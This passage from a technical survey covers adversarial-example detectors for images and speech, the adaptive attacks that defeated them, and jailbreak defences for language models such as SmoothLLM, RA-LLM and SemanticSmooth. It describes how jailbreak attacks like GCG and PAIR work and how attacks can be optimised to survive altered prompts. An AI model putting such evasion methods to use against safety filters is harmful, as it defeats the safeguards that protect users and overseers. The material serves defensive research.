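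Rotating or shifting an image leaves its content recognisable. Tian, Yang and Cai (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation*, used these transformations to detect nearly 99% of static attacks on two datasets. For MNIST, their method makes 45 altered copies of each image and collects the ten logits for each copy. A second neural network then uses all 450 numbers, rather than a threshold on a single score, to decide whether the image is an attack. Detection fell to around 70% when the attacker knew about the defence and the defender chose the transformations at random.

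The second network may matter as much as the rotation. Kantaros and colleagues tried similar rotations in VisionGuard, which uses only a threshold, and the rotations detected attacks poorly. Bit-depth reduction also performed poorly there, although it had worked very well on MNIST for Xu and colleagues. A transformation's success in one detector is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

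Flipping an image horizontally is an even simpler test, since a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection* (2019) compares a classifier's predictions on a picture and its horizontal flip. The divergence between them was usually larger for attacks than for ordinary pictures, but it also helped to identify ordinary pictures that the classifier got wrong. A large divergence can therefore come from an untampered picture that is hard to classify. This is useful to a defender who wants to withhold any unreliable answer, but it causes false alarms for one who wants to identify attackers.

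Cropping has been used for longer in purification than in detection. Earlier defences classified several crops of each picture instead of the original, which somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Attackers who knew about the defence have since defeated purification that relies on cropping, rotation or JPEG compression, as Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) recount in *WaveGuard*. These attackers optimised the attack through an approximation of the transformation or with expectation over transformation. Such an attack could also evade a detector if it produces the same wrong label before and after cropping, because the two predictions then agree.

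### The same test for speech

An attacker can make a speech recognition system transcribe a chosen phrase by adding quiet noise to a recording. A defender can alter the recording, transcribe it again and compare the two texts. A common measure of the difference is the character error rate, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the text.

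Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, first tried to remove adversarial perturbations from audio with transformations borrowed from image research, such as rounding, smoothing and lowering the sampling rate. These disrupted attacks made without knowledge of the defense, but adaptive attacks succeeded against all three at least 90% of the time.

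They then proposed a detector that resembles cropping in time. It transcribes the first half of a recording on its own and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript. In one example, the transcript of an ordinary sentence changed by only one letter, from "rats" to "raps". When an attack transcribed in full as "this is an adversarial example" was cut in half, the new transcript began "thes on adequate". The detector's AUROC was 0.936 on one speech dataset and 0.930 on another.

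Yang and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks. Their best one optimised the full recording and its first half together, and reduced the AUROC to 0.61 when the defender also cut at the halfway point. When the defender cut at a random point instead, the AUROC was 0.89, or 0.79 if the attacker had prepared for three cutting points. They concluded that the test resisted adaptive attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack code was faulty. Yang and colleagues had set no limit on how much noise the attack could add, so a working attack should always have succeeded eventually, even if it had to drown out the original speech.

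Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote their own version of the attack. It simultaneously steered the full recording towards the target phrase and each shortened recording, cut at 25%, 50% or 75%, towards the opening letters of that phrase. It produced the target phrase and fooled the randomised detector every time. The largest change to any sound sample had a median of 41 without the detector and 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536 values, so evading the detector required only slightly larger changes.

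WaveGuard applies five transformations to the whole recording and flags it if the character error rate between the transcripts from before and after is too high. Three are simple: lowering and restoring the sampling rate, rounding the samples to 6 bits, and filtering out very high and low frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. Mel inversion keeps only the strength of the sound in frequency bands spaced according to human hearing, then estimates a new waveform from those strengths. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes the sound as a source passing through a filter that represents the vocal tract, then resynthesises it.

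In tests with static attacks on 100 recordings, all five transformations gave a detection accuracy of at least 95% for attacks that aim at a specific phrase, and 83% to 92% for one that only garbles the transcript. WaveGuard detected even the phrase attack that had been optimised to survive room acoustics, so that attack's stability under room acoustics did not carry over to WaveGuard's transformations.

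Hussain and colleagues then built an adaptive attack designed to produce the target phrase in both transcripts. The table shows the average largest change to a sample once the attack had reduced the AUROC below 0.5. Against the undefended system, the same attack needed a change of 81, on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767.

| Transformation | Static AUROC | Adaptive AUROC | Largest change | Compared with no defence |
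|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 | 1.1 times |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 | 2.7 times |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 | 4.2 times |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.21 | 2,167 | 27 times |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.48 | 2,461 | 30 times |

The static results in the first column are almost identical, even though the results in the last column differ. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the attacks were more stable than ordinary recordings. Filtering barely increased the amount of noise the attacker needed, while LPC and mel inversion forced it well above the level that Hussain and colleagues consider audible. They argue that noise can survive these two transformations only if it alters the features that carry the speech. They also suggest that speech is harder to attack than images because the attacker has to preserve a whole sequence of letters through the transformation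 rather than one label.

The advantage of LPC and mel inversion is large, but its size depends on how good the attack was. With the change limited to 500, mel inversion still had an AUROC of 0.97 and LPC 0.94. But at that limit, the attack produced the exact target phrase in only 34% and 43% of the recordings even before the transformation, so many of the attacks the detector caught had already failed. A stronger search might evade both transformations with less noise.

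## Measuring how a classifier's scores move under random noise

Random noise can disrupt an attack just as squeezing does, but noise strong enough to restore the correct label tends to cause too many errors on ordinary inputs. Roth and colleagues therefore used noise only to detect attacks. Their 2019 detector measures which way the logits move when noise is added, whether or not the label changes. It caught about 99% of static attacks at a false positive rate of about 1%. Within a year, two teams had built attacks that it almost never caught.

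### The log-odds test

Suppose a classifier gives an image x the label y. For every other class k, the test computes the gap between two logits:

Gₖ(x) = logit of k − logit of y

Under the softmax formula, this gap equals log(pₖ / p_y), the logarithm of the odds of k against y, which is why it is called the "log-odds". Every gap is negative because y has the highest logit.

The detector then adds random noise η to many copies of the image and averages the change in each gap:

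Δₖ(x) = average of [Gₖ(x + η) − Gₖ(x)]

A positive value means that class k has gained on y. Some gain is normal, since noise makes a classifier less certain, but the usual amount depends on the two classes. A noisy dog may look more like a cat but hardly more like a truck. Roth and colleagues therefore measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the change for each pair of classes on ordinary training images, and used them to standardise the score:

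Zₖ(x) = (Δₖ(x) − μ) / σ

The detector flags the image if Zₖ(x) reaches the threshold for that pair of classes, for any k.

A classifier might give a doctored photograph of a cat logits of 15 for dog, 5 for cat and 1 for truck. Adding noise raises cat's logit relative to dog's from −10 to −6, and truck's from −14 to −13.5. If noise on ordinary dog pictures raises cat relative to dog by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and truck by 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standardised scores are 6 for cat and 0.5 for truck. With both thresholds at 3, the detector flags the picture because of the cat score, even though dog still leads cat by 6 logits after the noise.

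The scores can also help identify what the picture showed before the attack. The simplest correction picks the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most, here "cat". Roth and colleagues got better results with a small logistic regression for each predicted class. Each one was trained on PGD attacks, takes all the standardised scores as input and outputs a corrected label.

They set the thresholds on held-out ordinary and attacked images to maximise detection while keeping false positives below 1%. They used several noise distributions at several strengths, made 256 noisy copies for each combination, and took a majority vote among the results. Using only the best combination and fewer copies was about ten times faster and almost as accurate.

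### The cone and the first results

The test relies on the cone described earlier, in which the original class surrounds the attacked image. To show this cone, Roth and colleagues took flat slices through the space of images. Each slice passed through the clean image and the attacked image and extended in a random direction perpendicular to the line between them. They averaged the probability of the original class over many slices. The attacked image lay in a wedge where this probability was low, and it was higher on both sides.

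The table shows their main results against PGD. The attack could change each value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, five networks | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |

Correction also worked well. It raised the wide residual network's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, and accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 96.2% to 96.0%. An adversarially trained version of the same network correctly classified 55.2% of attacked images and 87.3% of clean ones. The comparison favours the log-odds test, however, because this PGD attack targeted the adversarially trained network directly but did not account for the detector.

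Roth and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that ran PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the input. Detection on the wide residual network fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives. From results like this, they concluded that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

### Two ways to get a high score

Tramèr and colleagues found out why that attack had done so poorly by splitting the score in two. Before standardisation, it is simply

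Δₖ(x) = (lead of y over k before noise) − (average lead of y over k after noise)

For the doctored cat, this is 10 − 6 = 4. An attack can therefore get a high score by being too sensitive to noise, which makes the second lead small, or by being overconfident, which makes the first lead large. Averaging PGD over noisy copies reduces only the sensitivity, so the attack remains overconfident.

Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched that image's logits as closely as possible. In the running example, this means copying the logits of a real dog photograph, including the modest lead of "dog" over "cat". With the same budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, logit matching always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks.

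A version of the detector with ten sources of noise takes more computation but did worse, catching 10%. Each extra source adds another chance of a false alarm, so the defender has to loosen the thresholds to keep the false positive rate the same.

Finally, they matched the logits on average over many noisy copies, which is expectation over transformation with a better objective. The attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector flagged ordinary images.

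### Detectors trained on the new attacks

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently arrived at a similar attack, which they call logit mimicry. For each class, they recorded the average logits of ordinary images, first without noise and then with it. The attack then alters an image so that its logits move towards the noise-free averages when no noise is added, and towards the noisy averages when it is.

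They also built a stronger detector by replacing the fixed formula with a small neural network. They trained it on an image's logits and its average logits under noise, so that it could learn any difference between attacked and ordinary images. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, for one noise level.

| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
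| Carlini–Wagner objective | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The middle row supports the diagnosis by Tramèr and colleagues. Averaging over noise made the attack harder for the log-odds test to detect but left other irregularities in the logits, which the trained detector found.

Hosseini and colleagues also repeated the measurement that had revealed the cone. They found the cone around the ordinary attacks but not around the mimicry attacks, which withstood noise nearly as well as clean images did. The cone therefore resulted from how the earlier attacks searched for manipulated images.

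Training the detector on mimicry attacks raised its detection of those attacks to 62.7%, still at 5% false positives. Hosseini and colleagues then built an attack that fooled both the classifier and the new detector, and detection fell to 1.7%. Next, they ran 25 rounds of attacking the detector and retraining it. The final version detected 83.1% of the original mimicry attacks but only 2.9% of new attacks designed against it.

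They conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That claim is broad for an experiment with one dataset, one classifier and a small detector that was given 1,000 new attacks per round. The experiment does show that a detector can get steadily better at recognising old attacks while remaining almost useless against the next one.

### Requiring instability as well

An attacker who wants a wrong label to survive noise can push the image deep into the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues note that such an attack had already defeated an earlier defence based on noise alone. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) designed a detector to catch these images too.

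An ordinary photograph withstands random noise but not a small, deliberately chosen change, and Yu and colleagues treat this vulnerability as a sign that the photograph is genuine. Their detector makes two checks:

- It adds Gaussian noise and sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities. A large total suggests an attack that stopped near the boundary.
- It attacks the image itself and counts the gradient steps needed to change the label. A large number suggests an attack that went too far into the wrong class.

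The detector runs the second check twice, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class, and flags the image if any of the three measurements exceeds its threshold.

An experiment on 1,000 ImageNet pictures shows why they wanted both checks. When the attacker ignored the detector, the noise check separated attacked images from ordinary ones perfectly. When the attacker also optimised for stability under noise, attacked images' scores began to overlap with those of ordinary images after about 100 optimisation steps. At roughly the same point, the number of steps needed to undo the attack began to rise, and after 400 optimisation steps that number separated most attacked images from ordinary ones.

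Yu and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack whose four-part objective rewarded a wrong label, stability under noise, and closeness to a boundary as judged by each version of the second check. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which often left visible distortion. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 49% of the attacks at a 20% false positive rate and at least 26% at a 10% rate, while feature squeezing caught almost none.

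The attacker seemed to face a trade-off between evading the noise check and evading the check towards a chosen class. With small optimisation steps, the noise check alone caught 58.5% of the PGD attacks and the check towards a chosen class caught 20.5%. With steps ten times larger, the figures were 6.6% and 72.4%.

Even with these results, the detector would be unsuitable for most purposes because it rejects one in five genuine pictures. It is also slow. The checks took about five seconds per ordinary image, while the noise check alone took less than a tenth of a second. Yu and colleagues also advise against using the detector on data like CIFAR-10. Their network for that dataset tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet one, and small images tend to lie further from a boundary, so ordinary pictures fit neither of the detector's assumptions well.

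### Searching between the clean image and the attack

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the four-part objective was too complicated to optimise well. They also found in the code that Yu and colleagues had run PGD with the raw gradient, whose length can be below 0.00001 when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when it is unsure. Standard PGD with a limit on each pixel uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step has the same size. With the raw gradient, the number of steps depended heavily on the classifier's confidence and was a poor measure of distance. This affected both the attack in Yu and colleagues' evaluation and the detector's second check.

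The new attack needed no combined objective. Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD to produce a confident attack x′ on a clean image x. They then searched the straight line between the two images:

x_α = α × x′ + (1 − α) × x

At α = 0 the point on the line is the clean image, and at α = 1 it is the full attack. If a point passes the noise check but takes too many steps to undo, it is too far into the wrong class, and the search moves back towards the clean image. If it fails the noise check but is easy to undo, it is too close to the boundary, and the search moves away from the clean image. Halving the interval each time soon finds a point that passes both checks, if one exists. If a point fails both, the attacker generates a new x′ and starts again.

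Within the original budget, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The detector caught none of the attacks on either dataset. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD in the second check, but they did not test this.

The linear classifier from the earlier noise calculation shows why such points can exist. An attack of length 2 is as stable under noise as the clean image, and a counter-attack must move either image equally far to change its label. A detector that accepts the clean image based on these two measurements must therefore also accept the attack. The second check prevents much longer attacks, but the attacker doesn't need them.

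Ordinary images meet both of the criteria that Yu and colleagues describe as mutually exclusive, so the criteria cannot exclude each other for every image. The detector is secure only if no misclassified image within the budget also meets both, but the line search found such an image for almost every picture.

### Known attacks and possible attacks

Roth and colleagues found that, on several networks and two datasets, noise moves the classifier's scores for images produced by PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack back towards the original class. But a detector can withstand informed attackers only if every misclassified image within the budget behaves this way. One exception near each picture is enough to defeat it, and no number of measurements on existing attacks can rule that exception out.

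Hosseini and colleagues give a reason to expect that some manipulated images won't be unusually sensitive to noise. A classifier can label images accurately whether or not attacks on it have this sensitivity, and training improves accuracy without enforcing the sensitivity. An attacker can therefore remove it and still get the wrong label.

Adaptive evaluations have the same gap. Roth and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both tested attacks aimed at their own detectors, and concluded too much when those attacks failed. Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which states that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They therefore regard resistance to earlier attacks, even adaptive ones, as only a sanity check.

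### Where the signal may still help

These attacks assume the attacker can compute gradients through the classifier. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested the log-odds detector against attackers who could not see the network's weights. These attackers sent pictures to the defended system, trained their own copy of the classifier on the labels it returned, and built attacks against the copy.

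When the weights were hidden from the attacker, the detector raised the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the system handled correctly by an average of 19.3 percentage points compared with no defence. Part of this gain may come from the fact that a flagged image gives the attacker no label to train on. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the average gain was only 2.3 points.

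Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the log-odds test would work on adversarially trained classifiers and whether a better attack exists. They expect logit matching to fail on these classifiers, citing earlier research that found it hard to make an image match the logits of another class. But an attacker only has to keep the drop in the lead below the thresholds, not copy a whole set of logits. The flatter boundary of such a network may also weaken the drift that the test measures.

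Researchers still use counter-attacks on suspicious images, and now also use them to recover the right label. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026), the defender takes an image that a detector has flagged, attacks it until the label changes, and uses the new label as the estimate of the original. If the first attack stopped just past the decision boundary, the original class is usually the nearest other class.

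The counter-attack recovered the right label at least 91% of the time against seven static attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Morimoto and colleagues also tried a majority vote over 25 noisy copies, but its success depended heavily on the amount of noise. For Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, voting recovered 14% of the labels with noise of length 0.01, 82% with length 1 and 15% with length 10. The counter-attack recovered all of them, since it computes a direction instead of relying on random noise.

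The counter-attack did much worse when the first attack had moved the image further. It recovered only 12–17% of the labels after FGSM attacks aimed at the classifier's fifth most likely class. One reason is that the regions of the wrong class and the original class may not touch, in which case the counter-attack moves the image into a third class.

Morimoto and colleagues paired their method with Attack as Defense, a 2021 detector that also counts the steps needed to change a label. It reverses Yu and colleagues' rule by flagging images whose labels change too easily. In one configuration on ImageNet, it caught 99.3% of static attacks and wrongly flagged 12.4% of ordinary images. The two rules suit different attackers, because one who searches for the smallest change ends near the boundary, while one who searches for stability under noise ends far from it. An attacker who stops at the distance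 typical of an ordinary image could pass both rules, and Morimoto and colleagues did not test an attack designed to do this.

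## Voting over randomly altered copies of a prompt

The noise detectors described so far rely on a pattern that an informed attacker can remove. Unlike them, a vote over noisy copies of an image comes with a proof that no sufficiently small change can alter the answer. Researchers have since applied voting to jailbreaks, but the proof for jailbreaks depends on the assumption that the attack is fragile.

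### The certificate for images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classify them all and return the most common class. Suppose there are only two classes and a share p of the copies come out as "panda". The Neyman–Pearson limit from the earlier noise calculation restricts how far any change of a given length can lower that share. "Panda" is certain to keep its majority against every change shorter than

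R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, the certified radius R is 0.64 if the classifier labels 90% of the copies as pandas and 1.16 if it labels 99% as pandas. With more than two classes, R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top class and the runner-up. The formula holds for any classifier, and Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from these two shares alone.

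The table gives their results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the vote is correct and guaranteed to stay the same within the radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A change of length 1 can alter 100 pixels by 25 levels each out of 255. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

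The certificate covers only the result of the vote, so the underlying classifier can still be wrong about the image without noise. The certificate does not cover changes longer than R, which include most rotations, and it does not guarantee that the answer is right. An attacker who moves an image far enough can obtain a wrong label that is also certified. There is also a small chance that a certificate is mistaken, because the defender estimates the vote shares from a sample of noisy copies.

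### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, applies the same idea to prompts:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Have a judge, which is a separate program or model, decide whether each response is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, return one of them at random. Otherwise, return one of the other responses at random.

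There are three ways to alter a copy. "Insert" adds a random character after each selected one, "swap" replaces each selected character with a random one, and "patch" replaces a block of consecutive characters. In a prompt of 168 characters with q = 10%, each method adds or replaces 16 characters. The defender doesn't know whether there is an attack or where it begins, so the changes can fall anywhere in the prompt.

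The design exploits the fragility of GCG suffixes, which, as described earlier, mostly stopped working once 10% of their characters had changed. Robey and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate to below 1% to inserts and patches in their text, but to swaps in a figure caption.

### When the vote is a detector

Robey and colleagues write that SmoothLLM combines the responses "to detect adversarial inputs", but it returns only an answer, without reporting whether it detected an attack. Suppose a jailbreak works on the original prompt and on two of ten altered copies. Most of the responses are harmless, so the user receives one of those eight. If someone else asks how to cook pasta, all ten responses are harmless and the vote has the same result, so its outcome cannot be used to distinguish a defeated attack from an ordinary question.

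To turn the vote into a detector, the defender has to look for disagreement. One option is to flag a prompt if the model answers the original but refuses many of the copies. Another is to compare the copies' responses with one another, as JailGuard does.

The judge also affects what the vote measures. For GCG, Robey and colleagues counted any response as a jailbreak unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". Even a harmless answer counted as a jailbreak, so the vote measured whether the model refused. The list also misjudged confused responses. With q at 20%, the model often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and this counted as a successful attack.

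### Results against four attacks

Besides GCG, Robey and colleagues tested three attacks. PAIR has one language model reword a request repeatedly until the target complies. RandomSearch combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by trial and error. AmpleGCG uses a model trained to produce suffixes like GCG's.

In the main results, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG to below 1% and those of RandomSearch and AmpleGCG to near zero. These are the best results from many combinations of N and q, and a defender cannot pick the best combination for an unknown attack. The next table gives attack success rates at fixed settings of N = 10 and q = 5%. It also includes a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability and does not test for instability.

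| Attack and model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

The filter stops GCG as well as SmoothLLM does, because GCG's suffixes are gibberish. SmoothLLM does better against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, but about half of the successful PAIR attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4 still succeeded against it.

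The result for RandomSearch does not hold for every model. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, cite benchmark results in which the attack succeeded 68% of the time on Vicuna with SmoothLLM, but never on Llama 2. In 2024, Robey and colleagues described their results as the state of the art, but in the 2025 journal version they claim only "improved robustness" against the four attacks.

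### The loss on ordinary tasks

Random typos also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, patches with q = 5% and N = 20 lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Swaps lowered the scores further, to 64.3% and 66.1%. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, Llama 2's score fell from 33.8% to about 25% at q = 5%, the score expected from guessing, although Robey and colleagues describe the scores on this test as particularly close to those without a defence.

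The loss is greater when the model has to write an answer that follows detailed instructions. Hase and colleagues found that 10% swaps reduced the share of prompts for which Vicuna followed every instruction from 47% to 24%.

One remedy is to use the copies only for the decision and then answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried this with a stricter vote, which counts a jailbreak as successful only if it works on all N copies. They report that performance on one instruction-following test returned to its level without the defense, while protection against PAIR and GCG stayed about the same. However, their rule as written answers the original prompt when the vote counts the jailbreak as unsuccessful, which would give the attacker the harmful answer. The reported attack success rates are too low for that, so the experiment probably answered the original prompt only if the model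 had answered every copy.

### The authors' adaptive test

GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to change, but SmoothLLM has no usable gradient because it samples random characters and then takes a vote. Averaging the gradients over altered copies also fails, because changing characters can change the number of tokens in the text, and the gradients then no longer match token by token.

Robey and colleagues therefore attacked a substitute for SmoothLLM that alters tokens instead of characters, which keeps the number of tokens fixed. They optimised each suffix for its average success over N altered copies, a form of expectation over transformation, and then tried it on SmoothLLM itself. These suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

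This is weak evidence of robustness. The suffixes were trained on one kind of change and tested on another, and the team reported only this one workaround for the missing gradient. An attacker can also work without gradients, as PAIR does, and later work has optimised jailbreaks to survive alteration.

### How many copies to use

Let a be the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The number of failures among N independent copies then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. A jailbreak needs more than half the votes, so the defence succeeds if at least N/2 copies fail:

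P(success) = Σ C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The table shows how the probability of a successful defence depends on a and N.

| a | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 37% | 24% |

Voting over more altered copies makes the defence more reliable only if most copies defeat the attack. If most copies still jailbreak the model, adding more makes the defence less reliable, because the attack is less likely to fail on a majority of them by chance.

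The defence works well with two copies because a tied vote counts as a failed attack, so the attack has to work on both copies. This helps explain why N = 2 with 10% swaps was enough to cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%.

To calculate a, Robey and colleagues use the simplification mentioned earlier, which they call "k-unstable": a suffix fails if at least k of its characters have changed and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and the defender swaps M characters in total. The chance that exactly i of the swaps fall in the suffix is

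C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

Summing this over every i from k upwards gives a, apart from a small correction for random replacements that happen to match the original character. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where the formula needs C(s, i), a slip that Kumarappan and Mehrotra correct.

The prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of about 96. If k = 5, swapping 5% of the characters (8) gives a ≈ 0.51, and ten copies stop the attack about 66% of the time. Swapping 10% raises a to 0.99, and the defence almost never fails. For an attack this fragile, altering more characters helps far more than adding copies.

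Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a simpler condition. The defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

a ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For a 95% success rate with ten copies, this condition requires a ≥ 0.89. They call the bound tight, but the exact sum shows that a = 0.70 is enough. The condition still shows that a must exceed one half by a margin that shrinks as N grows.

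Although the mathematics is similar, the guarantee for prompts is much weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues measure the vote on the given image and derive a radius within which the guarantee holds against every attack. Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is fragile, with a known k. Their calculation shows how voting can exploit that fragility, but the guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds a more stable suffix.

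### Allowing for attacks that sometimes survive

k-instability is too strict even for known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that attack success declines gradually as more characters are changed. For patches on Llama 2, their fitted curve still gives GCG a success rate of about 10% after ten changed characters and never falls below 4%, so no value of k satisfies the original definition.

They call a suffix "(k, ε)-unstable" if it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. For swaps, this gives

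a ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the swaps fall in the suffix)

Setting ε to zero restores the original assumption, apart from the correction for matching characters. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve for swaps then gives k = 6. With 24 swaps in a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix, a is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies, but by the voting formula two would stop 99.5% of the attacks.

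That figure depends on what the 5% means. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from the success rate over many suffixes, but the voting formula needs the rate for each suffix. If every suffix works on 5% of its altered copies, the vote stops nearly all the suffixes. If 5% of the suffixes work on every copy and the rest work on none, the average is the same, but the vote can't stop that 5% however many copies it uses. An attacker who can test suffixes first would pick from that 5%.

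The estimate also applies only to the attack and model the data came from. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR would need a higher k, and they assume an attacker who does not adapt to the altered copies.

### Dropping tokens and counting refusals

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) presents RA-LLM, a detector that first runs the model on the original prompt. If the model doesn't refuse, RA-LLM makes 20 copies of the prompt, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and checks whether the model's responses to them begin with a refusal. It rejects the prompt if more than 20% of the copies lead to refusals. Otherwise, it returns the answer to the original, unaltered prompt.

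The low threshold matters more than the type of change. If the model refuses 40% of the altered copies of a jailbreak, a majority vote over 20 copies would stop it only 24% of the time. RA-LLM requires only five refusals, so it would stop the jailbreak 95% of the time. But ordinary prompts also lose words, so the low threshold can lead RA-LLM to reject them too. If the model refuses 5% of the altered copies of an ordinary question, RA-LLM rejects the question about 0.3% of the time, but this rises to 37% if the model refuses 20% of the copies.

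In tests by Cao and colleagues, such rejections were rare:

| Attack and model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: RA-LLM | Ordinary requests answered: no defence | Ordinary requests answered: RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 98.7% | 10.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| GCG, Guanaco | 96.0% | 6.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks, GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 8.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The handwritten jailbreaks were five popular prompts from a public website, each combined with 30 harmful requests. These prompts are readable text, such as role-play, so deleting tokens can work against jailbreaks that aren't gibberish too.

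Cao and colleagues also prove that RA-LLM rejects certain attacks, but only if the harmful request is long enough compared with the text the attacker adds. With 30% of the tokens deleted, the request must be at least 2.3 times as long as the added text. The GCG suffixes that Robey and colleagues measured were longer than the requests themselves, so the theorem would not cover such attacks.

Cao and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks on RA-LLM, and all of them failed. Repeating the adversarial text up to five times, so that more of it would survive the deletions, lowered the success rate. Two automated attacks found no working prompt, and Cao and colleagues suspect that RA-LLM's fixed refusal message gave the search nothing to improve on. They also ran GCG with a random 30% of the tokens missing at each step, and the search made no progress. As with the image detectors, these failed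 searches do not rule out a stable attack.

### Rewriting the prompt

SemanticSmooth keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random typos with rewrites by a language model. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2024) uses seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small network learns which rewrites suit each prompt. It tends to choose summarising and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling or tense changes for ordinary requests, which stay almost intact.

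On Vicuna, this method reduced PAIR's success rate from 100% to 20%, compared with 46% for SmoothLLM with swaps. The instruction-following score fell only from 46.8% to 44.2%, while SmoothLLM lowered it to 18.7%. Much of the improvement came from the learned choice of rewrites, since with rewrites picked at random, PAIR succeeded 44% of the time and the instruction score was 30.7%. Ji and colleagues trained the network on other examples of GCG, PAIR and the same instruction test, so it may do worse on unfamiliar prompts.

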